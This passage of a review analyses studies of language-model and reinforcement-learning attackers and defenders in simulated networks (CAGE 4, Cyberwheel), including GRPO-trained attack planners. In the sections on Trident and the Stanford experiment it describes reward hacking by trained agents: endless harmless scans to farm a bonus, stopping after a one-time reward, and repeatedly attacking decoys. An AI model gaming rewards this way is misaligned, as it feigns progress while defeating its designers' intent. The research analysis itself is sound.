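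The language models had the opposite problem in CAGE 4, where they usually gained root access but rarely caused impact. gpt-oss gained root access in every game and caused impact in only 2 per cent. Foundation-Sec gained root access in 96 per cent of games and caused impact in 15 per cent, or 18 per cent if DegradeServices also counts. On Cyberwheel, the same two models caused impact in 44 to 61 per cent of the games where they gained root access. They were evidently able to choose the final action, so a general reluctance to do damage can't be the main explanation for their low impact rates in CAGE 4.

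Timing might be. In CAGE 4, the shortest complete attack takes ten steps:

1 (discovery) + 1 (fast scan) + 4 (exploit) + 2 (root access) + 2 (impact) = 10

After the exploit succeeds, the attacker needs four more steps to reach impact, while a Restore takes the defender five steps even if it starts immediately. In theory, an attacker that goes straight for impact can therefore finish first, but one that pauses to scan its surroundings may lose the machine. A policy can learn to hurry by playing against H-MARL Expert, but a language model could not learn how many steps it has from general writing about network intrusion.

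The published figures can't confirm this because, as Rice and colleagues point out, the October paper gives no counts of the actions in each game. Perhaps the models rarely tried Impact, or tried it and failed, or lost the host before they could. Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator drops orders to busy attackers, just as it does for busy defenders, and the October paper doesn't mention whether its executors check for this. Dropped orders waste tokens, but they should not stop a model that keeps asking for Impact, because its next order will go through once the agent is free.

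Where the attackers gained root access also matters, because a CAGE 4 game counts as one with root access even if the attacker escalated only on its starting machine in the undefended contractor network. gpt-oss may have done no more than this in many of its games.

The same doubt applies to the trained attackers' disruptions. Singh and colleagues put the attacker's average gain in the contractor network at about 60 points per game, nearly half of H-MARL Expert's published loss. In the October study, the trained attackers disrupted about one zone per game, but Shaikh and colleagues don't name the zones. If the disrupted zone was often the contractor network, the 78.5 per cent is much weaker evidence that the attackers can beat a learned defender. Splitting the existing results by zone would settle this without new games.

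### Scrambling the planner's goals

Shaikh and colleagues tested whether planning helped the trained attacker in CAGE 4 by scrambling the planner's goals before they reached the executor. The executor's action counts did not change. It had learned to ignore the planner, so the two-level attacker was in effect a single policy.

This is unsurprising, because a hierarchy works only if the lower level has some incentive to follow the upper one, and the October executor was not rewarded for doing so. It received the defenders' penalties in its own zone as reward, whether or not it had followed the planner's goal. The May executor gained a point each time it followed the planner's instructions.

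Shaikh and colleagues accept that the differences between their three trained attackers in CAGE 4 come from training the executors separately, not from the timing of new goals. Three runs of essentially the same design gave 68.5, 72.0 and 78.5 per cent. On the 100-host network, the three versions were 30 points apart and ranked in the opposite order. That also looks like chance variation in training, though they ran the scrambling test only in CAGE 4.

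Scrambling the goals of the language-model planners would be more revealing. The May hybrid would almost certainly act differently, since the planner sets the target of its orders. It is much less clear whether the hybrid would also take fewer hosts, and testing this would show how much the language model's strategy contributed after training.

### Why PPO failed in May and won in October

Both trained attackers used PPO in CAGE 4 against H-MARL Expert, yet one failed in every game and the other won more than three quarters. The October paper cites the earlier study but does not discuss the difference. Several things had changed:

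| | May, PPO alone | October, trained planner and executor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agents | One | Up to six, sharing one policy |
| Reward | Defender's losses plus bonuses for each stage | Defender's losses only |
| Executor's choice | One of ten action types | Several choices at once |
| Training | At least 20,000 games, up to 48 hours | Not stated |
| Success | A host taken by the attacker's own exploit | Any host disrupted |

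The May attacker did almost nothing except discover hosts, so it would also have failed under the October definition of success. However, its failure was specific to one reward and one design. The October results show that reinforcement learning without a language model can carry out a full attack in this game, so the claim that it is insufficient by itself is wrong.

It is harder to tell which change mattered most, but the number of agents is a strong candidate. CAGE 4 allows one attacking agent in each zone, and users' mistakes keep letting new ones in. A policy that controls up to six of them gets footholds inside the defended networks without exploiting anything, and can train on escalation and impact from there. The May attacker had to find the whole sequence from a single starting point.

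The May bonuses may also have done harm, because they gave PPO a small reward for discovering hosts, the stage it failed to get past. The October reward gave nothing for discovery alone. Separating these explanations would require training the May attacker with the October reward, and then with six agents.

### Foundation-Sec at 6.5 and 100 per cent

Foundation-Sec compromised a host in 6.5 per cent of its CAGE 4 games in the May paper and in 100 per cent in the October paper. Most of this difference probably comes from how the papers define a compromised host. The May paper counted only hosts that the attacker took with its own exploit. The October paper doesn't exclude the starting machine, and its Cyberwheel results suggest that it counts that machine. DeepHat had exactly 1.00 compromised host per game in Cyberwheel, and the paper describes the trained attackers as compromising their "entry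 host". TTCP's rules guarantee the attacker its starting machine for the whole CAGE 4 game, so if that machine counts, every CAGE 4 attacker would score 100 per cent even if it did nothing.

The 96 per cent figure for root access could have the same origin. A game in which the model gained root access on its starting machine and then achieved nothing else would count as root access in the October figures and as a failure in the May figures. So Foundation-Sec might have played much the same way both times.

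But its scaffold also changed. In May, each prompt produced one action. In October, the model first chose a tactic and a zone, then actions to suit them. DeepHat's results suggest that this change helped with breaking into hosts. It took a host in only 4 per cent of its games in May, but held an average of 7.81 hosts in October, more than any other attacker in CAGE 4. Attackers can also gain hosts through phishing, but the others faced the same careless users and ended up with fewer hosts, so DeepHat probably took some of its hosts itself.

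The definition also affects the advice to defenders. Shaikh and colleagues recommend concentrating detection and hardening on the later stages of an attack, rather than on reconnaissance or initial access, because every attacker reached compromise. But if the simulator gave every attacker its first machine, the experiments began after initial access and provide no evidence of how hard that step is.

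### Do reward and network size explain the reversal?

Shaikh and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that reinforcement learning wins where the network is compact and the reward is dense, arriving often enough to guide the attacker through each stage. In their view, a language model with security training wins where the network is large and escalation depends on knowledge the reward does not supply.

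The claim about reward conflicts with the paper's description of the experiments. In CAGE 4, the attackers earned nothing for discovery, scanning, compromise or root access until a disruption followed. On Cyberwheel, they earned points at every stage, including 20 for root access and 50 for impact. These rewards were on the same scale as the defender's usual losses.

A further bonus for overall progress gave the attacker 1 point for each host it had accessed, 10 for each with root access and 50 for each it had disrupted. The trained attackers therefore failed to learn escalation in a simulator that rewarded it. The reward was the same on both Cyberwheel networks, so it can't explain why the trained attackers won up to 81 per cent of games on one and none on the other.

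CAGE 4's reward may be somewhat denser than it looks. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so it scores when it provokes a Restore that keeps users from working, and early break-ins could earn points long before any impact. But the attacker still gets no specific reward for root access, the stage the trained attackers missed on the large network.

Network size is a better explanation, but the two networks also differed in other ways. The 100-host network had links between its subnets, while the 1,010-host network had none, so an attacker there could never leave the subnet it started in. Games lasted 150 steps on one network and 100 on the other, and each network had its own trained defender and attackers.

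Shaikh and colleagues are right that the missing links could not have blocked escalation directly, because escalation requires no movement. But the missing links could still have made escalation harder to learn. An attacker confined to one subnet gains access to fewer machines than one that can move around a connected network, so it has fewer chances to discover escalation during training.

The lack of links also makes "large" a doubtful description. If an attacker can reach only its own subnet, most of the 1,010 hosts are irrelevant to it, and it may be operating on only a few dozen machines. The trained attackers discovered 21 to 50 hosts, which is consistent with this. Foundation-Sec's nearly equal scores on the two networks would then not be very surprising, and would not show that it copes well with scale.

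Network size could still hurt a trained attacker, depending on how it represents the network. If its executor has to choose one of 1,010 hosts as well as an action, then early in training, when choices are almost random, it would hardly ever try to escalate on the one machine where that could work. A language model that reads a short summary of the hosts it controls does not have this problem. The paper does not explain how the executor chooses a host, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a trained attacker that applies the same calculation to every host, as KEEP does for defense, might succeed on the large network without a language model.

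The effect of the links should be easy to test. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) explains that in Cyberwheel, each connected subnet has an interface on a router, and a configuration file lists the routers, subnets and hosts. Researchers could add the missing links to the 1,010-host network, remove them from the 100-host one, and retrain the attackers on both. Until someone does, there is little support for Shaikh and colleagues' warning that large enterprises face the greatest risk from language-model attackers, especially since real companies connect their subnets.

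The defenders may have differed in strength too. In experiments by Doppalapudi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, Cyberwheel's scripted attacker caused impact in 5.1 per cent of steps against a trained defender on 100 hosts and in 15.2 per cent on 1,010. If the October defenders also weakened on larger networks, the trained attackers lost all their games against the weaker defender, and Foundation-Sec won 55 per cent of its games against the weaker defender too.

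Neither of Shaikh and colleagues' studies includes a scripted attacker for comparison. The fixed script's impact rate of 15.2 per cent means about 15 impacts in an average game of 100 steps. The comparison is rough because the defender and the network's links may not have been the same as in October. In CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues' harsher script raised H-MARL Expert's average loss from about 136 to 843 points. A script like that might well disrupt a host more often than either the trained attackers or the language models did.

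## Language models trained by playing against a defender

A trained attacker may beat a prompted language model because it has played against the defender before or because it is a different kind of system. Training a language model in the same games helps to separate these explanations, because the trained and prompted versions of the model differ only in their experience.

### Learning from good examples

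An early way to prepare a language model for these games was imitation. In *Hackphyr*, Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024) trained Zephyr-7B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, as an attacker for NetSecGame. They built a dataset of good actions and trained the model to reproduce them. This method is called distilled supervised fine-tuning because a stronger model, such as GPT-4, supplies the example answers. To save computing power, they trained small matrices added to the network and left the original weights unchanged.

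*AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (Stratosphere IPS, 2025), a later summary from the same team, reports that Hackphyr won 94 per cent of its games in the simpler scenarios without a defender, close to GPT-4's perfect score. The original Zephyr had no clear strategy and kept repeating actions or trying invalid ones. Training on examples alone therefore brought a small model near the level of a much larger one, at least in an easy game and by the standards of 2024.

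When Hackphyr had no clear next step, it often went back to searching hosts for services, sometimes for a long time in games it lost. Without a defender, this only wastes moves, but with one, this kind of repetition sets off NetSecGame's alarm. Hackphyr was trained on a fixed set of correct moves, so unlike the Q-learning agent, it was never penalized in training for setting off the alarm.

### One decision per game

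Ryozo Masukawa and colleagues trained a language model by play in *Trident*, using both CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel. Their attacker does not consult a language model during the game. It settles on a strategy beforehand, in four steps:

1. A summariser reads the log of an earlier game. Ordinary code keeps every successful exploit, escalation and impact, plus a random sample of the failures and scans, and a language model with 14 billion parameters condenses the result.
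2. A planner, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, reads the summary and writes a strategy.
3. A coder, another 7-billion-parameter model, turns the strategy into a Python program. If the program crashes in a trial run, the coder sees the error message and can try again, up to a limit of three attempts.
4. The program plays a whole game against the defender, and ordinary code calculates a reward from the log.

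Only the planner learns, while the weights of the other two models and the defender stay fixed. The planner makes one choice per game and then receives its reward, so this is a "contextual bandit" problem, which is much simpler than one where each action affects the next decision.

The earlier games come from a collection of 13,744 games between scripted attackers and trained defenders. The attackers used twelve scripts in the CAGE 4 games and five in the Cyberwheel games.

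The planner's program controls only part of the attacker's behavior. In CAGE 4, it replaces three functions of the standard scripted attacker: the table of action probabilities, the priorities for choosing a host, and the processing of new observations. The script still carries out the individual steps. In Cyberwheel, the program only picks the next host to attack, and the steps on that host follow the usual order. This design avoids many coding errors and gives even an untrained planner a working attacker to start from.

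The reward in CAGE 4 depends on what the attacker achieves:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Root access gained | +0.3 |
| Impact | +0.2 |
| User-level access gained | +0.1 |
| Successful scan | +0.05 |
| Invalid action | −0.05 |
| Failed exploit | −0.1 |
| Program still crashes after all repairs | −5 |
| No program at all | −10 |
| Each attempt to read hidden simulator data | −10 |

Repeated impacts on the same host earn full points, so the planner has an incentive to keep attacking machines it already controls. Fifty impacts on one host earn 10 points, the same as one impact on each of fifty hosts.

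There is also an efficiency bonus, equal to twice the number of successes divided by the length of the game. Masukawa and colleagues included it to encourage fast attacks, but it cannot do so in CAGE 4 if every game lasts 500 steps, because each success then adds 2 ÷ 500 = 0.004 points whether it comes early or late. When they removed the bonus, the average damage to H-MARL Expert hardly changed, but the results of the three training runs varied more. They take this as evidence that the bonus stabilises training, but three runs are too few to show this.

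Cyberwheel's standard reward function gives the attacker points for an impact on a decoy and gives the defender points for fooling the attacker. In an early version, the planner learned to attack decoys repeatedly, and both sides' rewards rose together. Adding a penalty of 0.5 points for each contact with a decoy stopped this.

### How GRPO turns results into training

Masukawa and colleagues trained the planner with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that became widely known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. PPO needs a critic to predict how much reward a situation usually brings. GRPO has no critic. It has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. In *Trident*, the planner writes eight strategies for each summary, and each one plays a game. The advantage of strategy i, which determines how strongly training favours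 or discourages it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the strategy's reward, G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation.

For example, if four strategies earned rewards of 8, 12, 16 and 20, the mean would be 14 and the standard deviation about 4.47, so their advantages would be −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training would make the two better strategies more probable and the two worse ones less probable. If all four had earned the same reward, the planner would have learned nothing from them.

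Suppose that the weakest program crashes and gets −5 instead of 8. The mean falls to 10.75, the standard deviation rises to about 9.52, and the advantages become −1.65, 0.13, 0.55 and 0.97. The strategy that earned 12 was below average before and is now slightly above it, although its score has not changed. The gap between the two best strategies has shrunk from 0.89 to 0.42, so the planner mostly learns to avoid crashing when a group includes a crash.

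This is why the repair attempts matter. In three training runs with repairs, H-MARL Expert's score ended at −843, −856 and −850. When the coder had only one attempt, the scores were −646, −1,358 and −741. The average damage was higher without repairs, but only because of the −1,358 run.

GRPO then changes the planner in small steps, as PPO does. For a summary C and a strategy cᵢ, let ρᵢ be the new probability of writing cᵢ divided by the old one. Training maximises the average over the group of

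min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL

The clip function applies the same limit as in PPO, and ε sets the size of that limit. KL measures how far the planner has moved from the original language model, and β sets the penalty for moving. β was a hundred times as large in Cyberwheel (0.05) as in CAGE 4 (0.0005).

The published CAGE 4 results come after 150 updates, each based on two summaries with eight strategies per summary. That makes 2,400 games, or 1.2 million simulator steps, for each defender.

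### Damage to the defenders

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each of four CAGE 4 defenders and one Cyberwheel defender. The CAGE 4 defenders were KEEP, which they retrained; H-MARL Expert, for which they used the released weights; another version of H-MARL, probably the one that learns which sub-policy to use; and "MARL", a simpler team whose five agents each learned with PPO from their own observations. The table gives the defenders' average scores and, for the four CAGE 4 defenders, the average increase in loss over the standard script.

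| Attacker | KEEP, retrained | H-MARL Expert | Other H-MARL | MARL | Average increase in loss | Cyberwheel defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | – | 4,575 |
| PPO attacker | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | 36% | −66 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 49% | 1,919 |
| Untrained 7B planner, reasoning step by step | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 52% | 1,729 |
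| Untrained 7B planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 183% | 2,108 |
| Trained 7B planner | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 628% | 36 |

The last two rows are the cleanest test of experience in this literature, because the model, the prompts and the other parts of the attacker are the same in both. Training raised the average damage from 183 to 628 per cent. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because Masukawa and colleagues left out games in which an untrained planner's program failed but counted the trained planner's failures against it.

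GPT-4o's low score is weak evidence about larger models, because Masukawa and colleagues developed the prompts by trial and error with the 7B model and found it too expensive to do the same for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also well behind today's best models. The instruction to reason step by step made the untrained planner much less effective against every CAGE 4 defender, but slightly more effective in Cyberwheel. Extra deliberation had similarly mixed effects on the CAGE 2 defenders.

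The PPO attacker's average of 36 per cent is misleading because it depends heavily on the unusual "other H-MARL" defender, which lost 941 points to the standard script and only 315 to the PPO attacker. Without that defender, the PPO attacker's average is 71 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o's 69, while the trained planner's is 791. The defender may also be faulty, since Rice and colleagues cite another paper in which H-MARL with the learned choice of sub-policies scored −181.62.

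Even so, the PPO attacker did far worse in CAGE 4 than the trained planner, despite training for 4 million steps, more than three times as many as the planner. The PPO attacker replaced the script's choice of hosts and actions, so it had to learn the order of an attack by itself. No filter removed impossible actions, and choosing one wasted a turn and incurred a small penalty. The planner only had to improve an attacker that already followed that order, so language alone cannot account for the difference in their results.

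In Cyberwheel, on a network of only 15 hosts, the PPO attacker did slightly better than the trained planner, and both reduced the defender's reward to almost zero. The defender earns reward largely by luring the attacker into decoys, so a score near zero shows that the attackers had stopped falling for them. It is weaker evidence that they damaged real servers, because an attacker that did nothing would presumably also leave the defender near zero.

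One of the planner's Cyberwheel programs avoided decoys by giving up on a host after the attacker failed three times to find services on it. The standard script has no such rule. The rule is sensible, and a person can read it in the program's code but could not read such a rule in the weights of a PPO policy.

### A hand-written attacker for comparison

Rice and colleagues' harsh scripted attacker is a useful check on how much the language model contributed to these results. They wrote it in the format of Trident's planner, without a language model or a search for good settings. It makes two changes to the standard script, which Trident's programs also edit.

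It moves through the attack stages faster. Once it has scanned a host, it exploits that host with a probability of at least 80 per cent, whereas the standard script sometimes uses 50 per cent. When it has user-level access in a zone it has not yet surveyed, the probability of trying to gain root access rises from 50 to 90 per cent. It also returns to machines it already controls, giving 64 per cent of the weight to hosts where it has root access when it picks its next host.

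To find out which change matters more, Rice and colleagues ran the released KEEP against a series of milder versions. All but the standard script use the faster attack stages:

| Attacker | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|
| Standard script | −187 |
| Faster stages, hosts chosen at random | −317 |
| 4% of the weight on root hosts | −325 |
| 16% | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64% | −1,116 |

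About 130 of the 928 extra points come from the faster stages, and the other 800 or so come from returning to hosts where the attacker already has root access. Each further Impact or DegradeServices action on such a host can cost the defender more points, but the standard script often explores instead.

Trident's planner found the same weakness. In Masukawa and colleagues' published CAGE 4 example, the planner calls for a shift from discovery to exploitation, so the coder gives hosts with root access a priority of 30, hosts with user access 20, and all others 10. If there are hosts in each of the script's eight states, root hosts get 60 of 140 points, or 43 per cent of the weight. That share is between those of two of the milder versions in the table.

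The trained planner and the hand-written attacker, which was based on guesswork, did about equally well against H-MARL Expert. The planner lowered the defender's score to −849.85. The hand-written attacker lowered it to −842.76, or to −883.09 when Rice and colleagues averaged six repeats. An attacker can lower the score further, since the one lucky training run without repairs reached −1,358.

Against KEEP, the trained planner did much more damage than the hand-written attacker (−2,083.68 versus −1,115.65). But the two attackers faced different versions of KEEP, because Rice and colleagues used the released defender, while Masukawa and colleagues trained their own. The KEEP weights in Trident's code repository come from a larger network with different training settings from those described in the paper, and it is unclear whether those weights produced the published score. The two versions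 score about the same against the standard script, but one may still be more vulnerable to an attacker new to both. Running the hand-written attacker against the retrained KEEP would show how much of the gap is due to the planner.

### What the language model added

The hand-written attacker is not completely independent evidence. Rice and colleagues knew *Trident*, including its example with high priorities for root hosts, so part of their idea may have come from the language model.

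The idea may not have originated with the planner either. One of the twelve scripts that supplied its CAGE 4 training games is ten times as likely to choose hosts with root access, and is weighted towards degrading services there. The planner therefore read summaries of games in which an attacker did much the same thing. When Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight of the other scripts, it lost only 99 to 206 points, so most of the training games contained no comparable attack. They did not test the script that favours root hosts.

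Masukawa and colleagues removed the efficiency bonus, the repairs and the decoy penalty in separate experiments but left the summaries in place, so it is hard to know how much the summaries matter. CAGE 4 generates a new network for each game, so the log of an old game contains little information about the machines the planner will attack next. After training, the planner might write nearly the same strategy whatever summary it reads. Giving it an empty summary, or one from a game against a different defender, would test this.

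A stronger test would replace the planner with a simple program that tries random priorities and probabilities for 2,400 games and keeps the best. This program might do as much damage as the trained planner, since in the series of milder attackers, changing one number, the weight on root hosts, was enough to multiply KEEP's losses. If it did, the language model would just be tuning a script, with more computation than the task needs. If it fell well short, especially against KEEP, that would be good evidence that the planner's programs contain something more than good settings.

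*Trident* shows that a language model can learn to attack a particular defender and that practice greatly improves its results. It doesn't show that this learning depends on knowledge of language or security. The untrained planner's results are better evidence for the value of that knowledge because, without any practice, the planner did nearly three times as much damage as the standard script. It would still be useful to compare the planner with randomly chosen edits to the script.

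### Writing a program or choosing each step

Most language-model agents in earlier experiments chose each action separately during the game. In a CAGE 4 game, which has 500 steps and up to six attacking agents, this could take thousands of replies. Trident's attacker needs only a few replies per game, however long the game is, because it writes a program in advance and all attacking agents run it. GRPO requires thousands of complete games, which would be very slow if a model had to reply at every step, as it did in Castro and colleagues' experiments.

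A program also avoids several problems that make step-by-step agents lose points. The coder can fix errors before the game begins, so a misspelled host name does not waste a turn. Trident's programs also inherit the standard script's check for unfinished actions, so they do not send orders that the simulator would ignore.

The drawback is that the model cannot revise its program during the game. The program can react to events, as the rule for abandoning suspicious hosts does, but only to events that the planner wrote rules for in advance. A model that chooses each action could in principle respond to unexpected moves by the defender. Shaikh and colleagues' prompted attackers made little use of this ability and rarely disrupted a host when they faced the H-MARL Expert defender in CAGE 4, whereas the untrained 7B planner more than quadrupled that defender's losses.

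These results do not prove that programs are better, because they use different measures and the script handled much of the planning. A direct test would use the same model, script and defender, and compare having the model edit the script once with having it choose among the script's options at every step.

A step-by-step agent must learn which of its many actions led to a good or bad result. A planner that writes one program gets a single reward for it, which is simpler, but the reward does not indicate which part of the program helped. Trident scores each strategy after only one game of CAGE 4, and luck has a large influence on a single game, so the planner needs many games for the luck to average out.

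Defenders can also use whole strategies. *Advancing LLM-Based Security Automation with Customized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a system that gives a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B a short summary of attack alerts and a list of the available security tools. The model writes a group of strategies, and the system tests each one in its own set of virtual machines, with an attacking and a defending side. The model then uses the results to refine its strategies. Virtual machines run real software, so these trials should be more realistic than CAGE 4 games, though probably slower.

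### Training the attacker and defender together

In all of Trident's experiments, the defender stayed the same while the attacker trained. A real defender would adapt, and an attack that relies on one fixed habit might soon stop working. In 2026, two Stanford University students trained an attacker and a defender against each other at the same time, on a small network of real services running in containers (isolated software environments). The network had a web server, a name server, a file server and a database, all with deliberate weaknesses.

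Each side combined a small policy, which picked a host and a type of tool, with Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model that wrote the command. Both were trained with PPO. A filter blocked destructive commands and anything aimed outside the network. The attacker earned points as it advanced from stealing login details to running commands on a host, then to reading a protected user file, and finally to reading one that requires root access. The defender lost as many points as the attacker gained and earned points for closing weaknesses.

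| Share of games in which the attacker | Untrained pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| stole login details | 5% | 71% |
| ran commands on a target host | 5% | 21% |
| read a protected user file | 2% | 21% |
| read a root-only file | 0% | 3% |

The 3 per cent represents a single game, in which the attacker found login details in the database, used them to enter other machines, and then exploited a badly protected maintenance script to get root access. The defender improved mainly at using its tools, with the share of valid commands rising from 51 to 76 per cent. It learned to remove vulnerable web pages and tighten settings, but within a game it tended to repeat the fix that worked most reliably. In one game, it went through the web server's faulty pages one after another while the attacker logged in with a stolen password.

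The rates come from one training run and include games from early in training, so a fully trained attacker might do better. They also cannot show whether training the two sides together helped. Testing this would require training a second attacker for just as long against a fixed defender, then having both attackers play the same new opponent.

The project's failures are at least as informative as its successes, because several versions of the reward taught the agents the wrong thing:

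- A bonus for valid commands led the attacker to scan ports again and again. Each scan was harmless and earned a little, so a long game of scanning paid well.
- A one-time bonus for stealing login details led it to steal them and then stop.
- Another version paid the attacker whenever a check found that weaknesses still existed, which rewarded it for doing nothing.
- With hardly any positive rewards, the language model began to produce broken commands and text unrelated to the task.

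A smaller model with 2 billion parameters learned to send connection tests that had no effect. Its average reward rose steadily, but its attacks got no further. After training, the larger model's attacks got further, but its average reward was lower than the untrained model's. The trained attacker attempted difficult break-ins, which often failed and lost points, while the untrained one stuck to safe scans.

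The students fixed most of this by making the bonus for valid commands small, penalising repeated scans, and removing the separate bonus for stolen login details. The attacker reached the root-only file only after these changes. The PPO attacker in Shaikh and colleagues' May study had got stuck in a similar way, collecting small rewards for discovering hosts. Language models learn from text that scanning is only the start of an attack, but this knowledge doesn't stop them from scanning all game once training rewards them for it.

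## Systems that combine a language model with reinforcement learning

Researchers have combined language models and trained agents in several ways. In Castro and colleagues' mixed team, a language model played alongside four KEEP agents, and in Shaikh and colleagues' hybrid attacker, one set goals for a PPO policy. In systems that connect the two more closely, trained agents can advise a language model during a game, or a language model can guide an agent's training or help set its reward.

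This kind of help may make the agent learn faster and reach a given score after fewer games, or it may lead to a better final policy than the agent would have found alone, however long it trained. If both agents stop training while the unaided one is still improving, faster learning looks like a better final policy, so only long training runs can distinguish the two effects.

### Trained agents advising a language model

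SecurityBot, introduced by Yan, Zhang and Huang (2024) in *Depending on yourself when you should*, is the oldest of these systems. In it, agents trained with reinforcement learning advise GPT-3.5. SecurityBot played both attacker and defender in CAGE 1, the predecessor of CAGE 2, on a network of the same size. At each step, the attacker gained points for each host equal to the host's value multiplied by the attacker's level of access to it, and the defender lost the same number of points. Full control of an operational host was worth 8.9 points per step, a hundred times as much as full control of a user machine.

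Each move works like this:

1. Code lists the possible actions and retrieves two past steps from memory, chosen for their importance, recency and similarity to the present situation.
2. An "independence" value determines whether GPT-3.5 sees advice. Below 0.6, it gets the adviser's top suggestion. The value drifts upwards during the game. Yan and colleagues also wanted it to rise when the model did well on its own, but their published formula has the opposite sign in that case, which may be a misprint.
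3. If the model has repeated an action within three steps, or its reward has not risen for five, code strikes the suspicious actions off the list and offers the adviser's top three suggestions.
4. GPT-3.5 chooses an action, with or without following the advice.

The advisers learned by PPO, a deep Q-network and A3C, another reinforcement learning method. Each trained for 4,000 games with default settings.

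As an attacker, PPO alone targeted the valuable operational hosts early, and then its performance levelled off. GPT-3.5 alone started slowly, spread through the network, and earned more reward per step than PPO from about step 53 of 100. The two combined did better than either alone throughout the game. As a defender, GPT-3.5 alone beat PPO alone after the opening, and adding PPO's advice improved its results only slightly.

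PPO clearly contributed knowledge of where the points were. GPT-3.5's contribution is harder to identify because SecurityBot also has ordinary code to prevent it from repeating one action, which was the trained agents' main late-game fault. Yan and colleagues did not give PPO the same code. Banning repeated actions greatly improved even the random attacker in NetSecGame, so the code could explain a good part of SecurityBot's gain.

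Adding more advisers did not reliably improve performance. When all three were available, the system showed GPT-3.5 the most confident suggestion, and in the attack games 76 per cent of suggestions came from the weak deep Q-network. GPT-3.5 accepted only 5 per cent of these, compared with 35 per cent of PPO's, so it had some ability to recognise bad advice. However, it still attacked less effectively than when PPO was its only adviser.

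In defence, using three advisers gave the best average result, although GPT-3.5 accepted fewer than 5 per cent of their suggestions. With so little advice accepted and only five runs per condition, chance is a likely explanation. The results also do not show that the combination would beat a well-trained agent. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune their advisers, and attribute PPO's early plateau partly to insufficient training.

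### A language model as teacher

SecurityBot needs its language model for every game. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) used one only at the start of training, so the finished defender runs without it. Their teacher model was Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters and extra training on security texts. They chose it from four such models because it scored highest on a test of 100 invented CAGE 2 situations, though its 45.5 points out of 100 were well below expert level.

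At each step, code condenses the state of the network into a prompt, and the teacher recommends an action on a host. The recommendation affects the student, a PPO agent, in two ways. First, a mask changes the probabilities from which the student draws its action:

π′(a) = π(a)m(a) ÷ Σ π(b)m(b)

Here π is the student's own policy, the sum runs over all actions b, and m is 1 for the recommended action and c for every other action. When c is 0, the student always follows the teacher. The mask weakens as c rises and has no effect once c reaches 1.

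The student learns very little from the mask alone. If it would choose the recommended action with probability 0.02 without the mask, the mask raises this to 1 at c = 0, but only to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25), or about 0.08, at c = 0.25. The student would therefore play much worse as soon as the mask began to fade.

Tholl and colleagues therefore also changed what the student learns from. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, it minimises

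σL + (1 − σ)(−log π(a*))

where L is the usual PPO loss and a* is the recommended action. The second term is large when the student thinks the recommendation improbable, and σ rises from 0 to 1 as the teacher's influence fades. Full guidance lasted for 32 games and had gone completely by game 64.

Training on a single recommendation per step made the student overconfident. After 80 games of learning only from the teacher, it gave one action a probability of 99.96 per cent, whereas an agent trained without the teacher gave its most likely action 55 per cent after 10,000 games. PPO improves by comparing the actions it tries, so a student that almost always takes the same action has little to compare. Tholl and colleagues got better results by training the student to match a probability distribution over actions, which they computed by multiplying the language model's probability for each type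 of action by its probability for each host. Just after the guidance ended, the average reward was about 68 with this method and 59 with single recommendations.

The guided agent's early lead was large. It began at an average reward of about 55, against 25 for PPO alone, over ten training runs. PPO alone caught up at around game 4,800, and the final policies were about equally good. The teacher therefore produced faster learning but no better final policy. (Rewards in this version of CAGE 2 can be positive, so they are not comparable with contest scores.)

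The guided agent may not save time by playing fewer games. Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B took about 3.7 seconds to produce each new reply on a powerful server, while PPO makes each decision in milliseconds. If games lasted 32 steps, as they did in the group's next study, 64 guided games would need about 2,000 replies, which could take up to two hours. The unaided agent might play its extra 4,500 games in less time.

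Before using a language model as the teacher, Tholl and colleagues tried simpler ways to pass on advice from a trained agent. In one, they added the teacher's recommended action to the student's observations and gave the student a bonus of up to 2.5 points for following it. This produced no visible improvement, so a simple bonus could not replace the mask and the extra loss, at least with that teacher.

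### Copying the teacher into a small agent

There is little reason to go back to training the student on the game's reward if it will never play as well as its teacher. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the same 8-billion-parameter model. They first added a structured procedure for choosing an action to the model's prompt, which raised its average reward by about 35 per cent, to roughly 70.

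The student was a network with 64,910 parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth of the teacher's size. For 240 games it carried out the teacher's recommendations and trained only on the loss −log π(a*), where a* is the recommended action. It then played without the teacher or further training, and kept most or all of the teacher's performance.

The small agent is the best candidate for a better final policy than PPO alone produces. Tholl and colleagues ran PPO alone for 50,000 games, or 1.6 million steps. After game 23,000, PPO's average sometimes rose above the small agent's but never stayed there. Some of the ten PPO runs beat the small agent, so PPO can find better policies. But the small agent did better than a typical run of this particular PPO set-up, and its results varied much less.

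A second student gradually switched from learning from the teacher to learning from the game's reward, as in the 2025 study. It matched the small agent at first, then declined until it was no better than PPO alone. Tholl and colleagues tried seven remedies, including a slower switch, different learning rates and a critic already trained on 10,000 games. Some slowed the decline, but none produced an agent that consistently beat the teacher.

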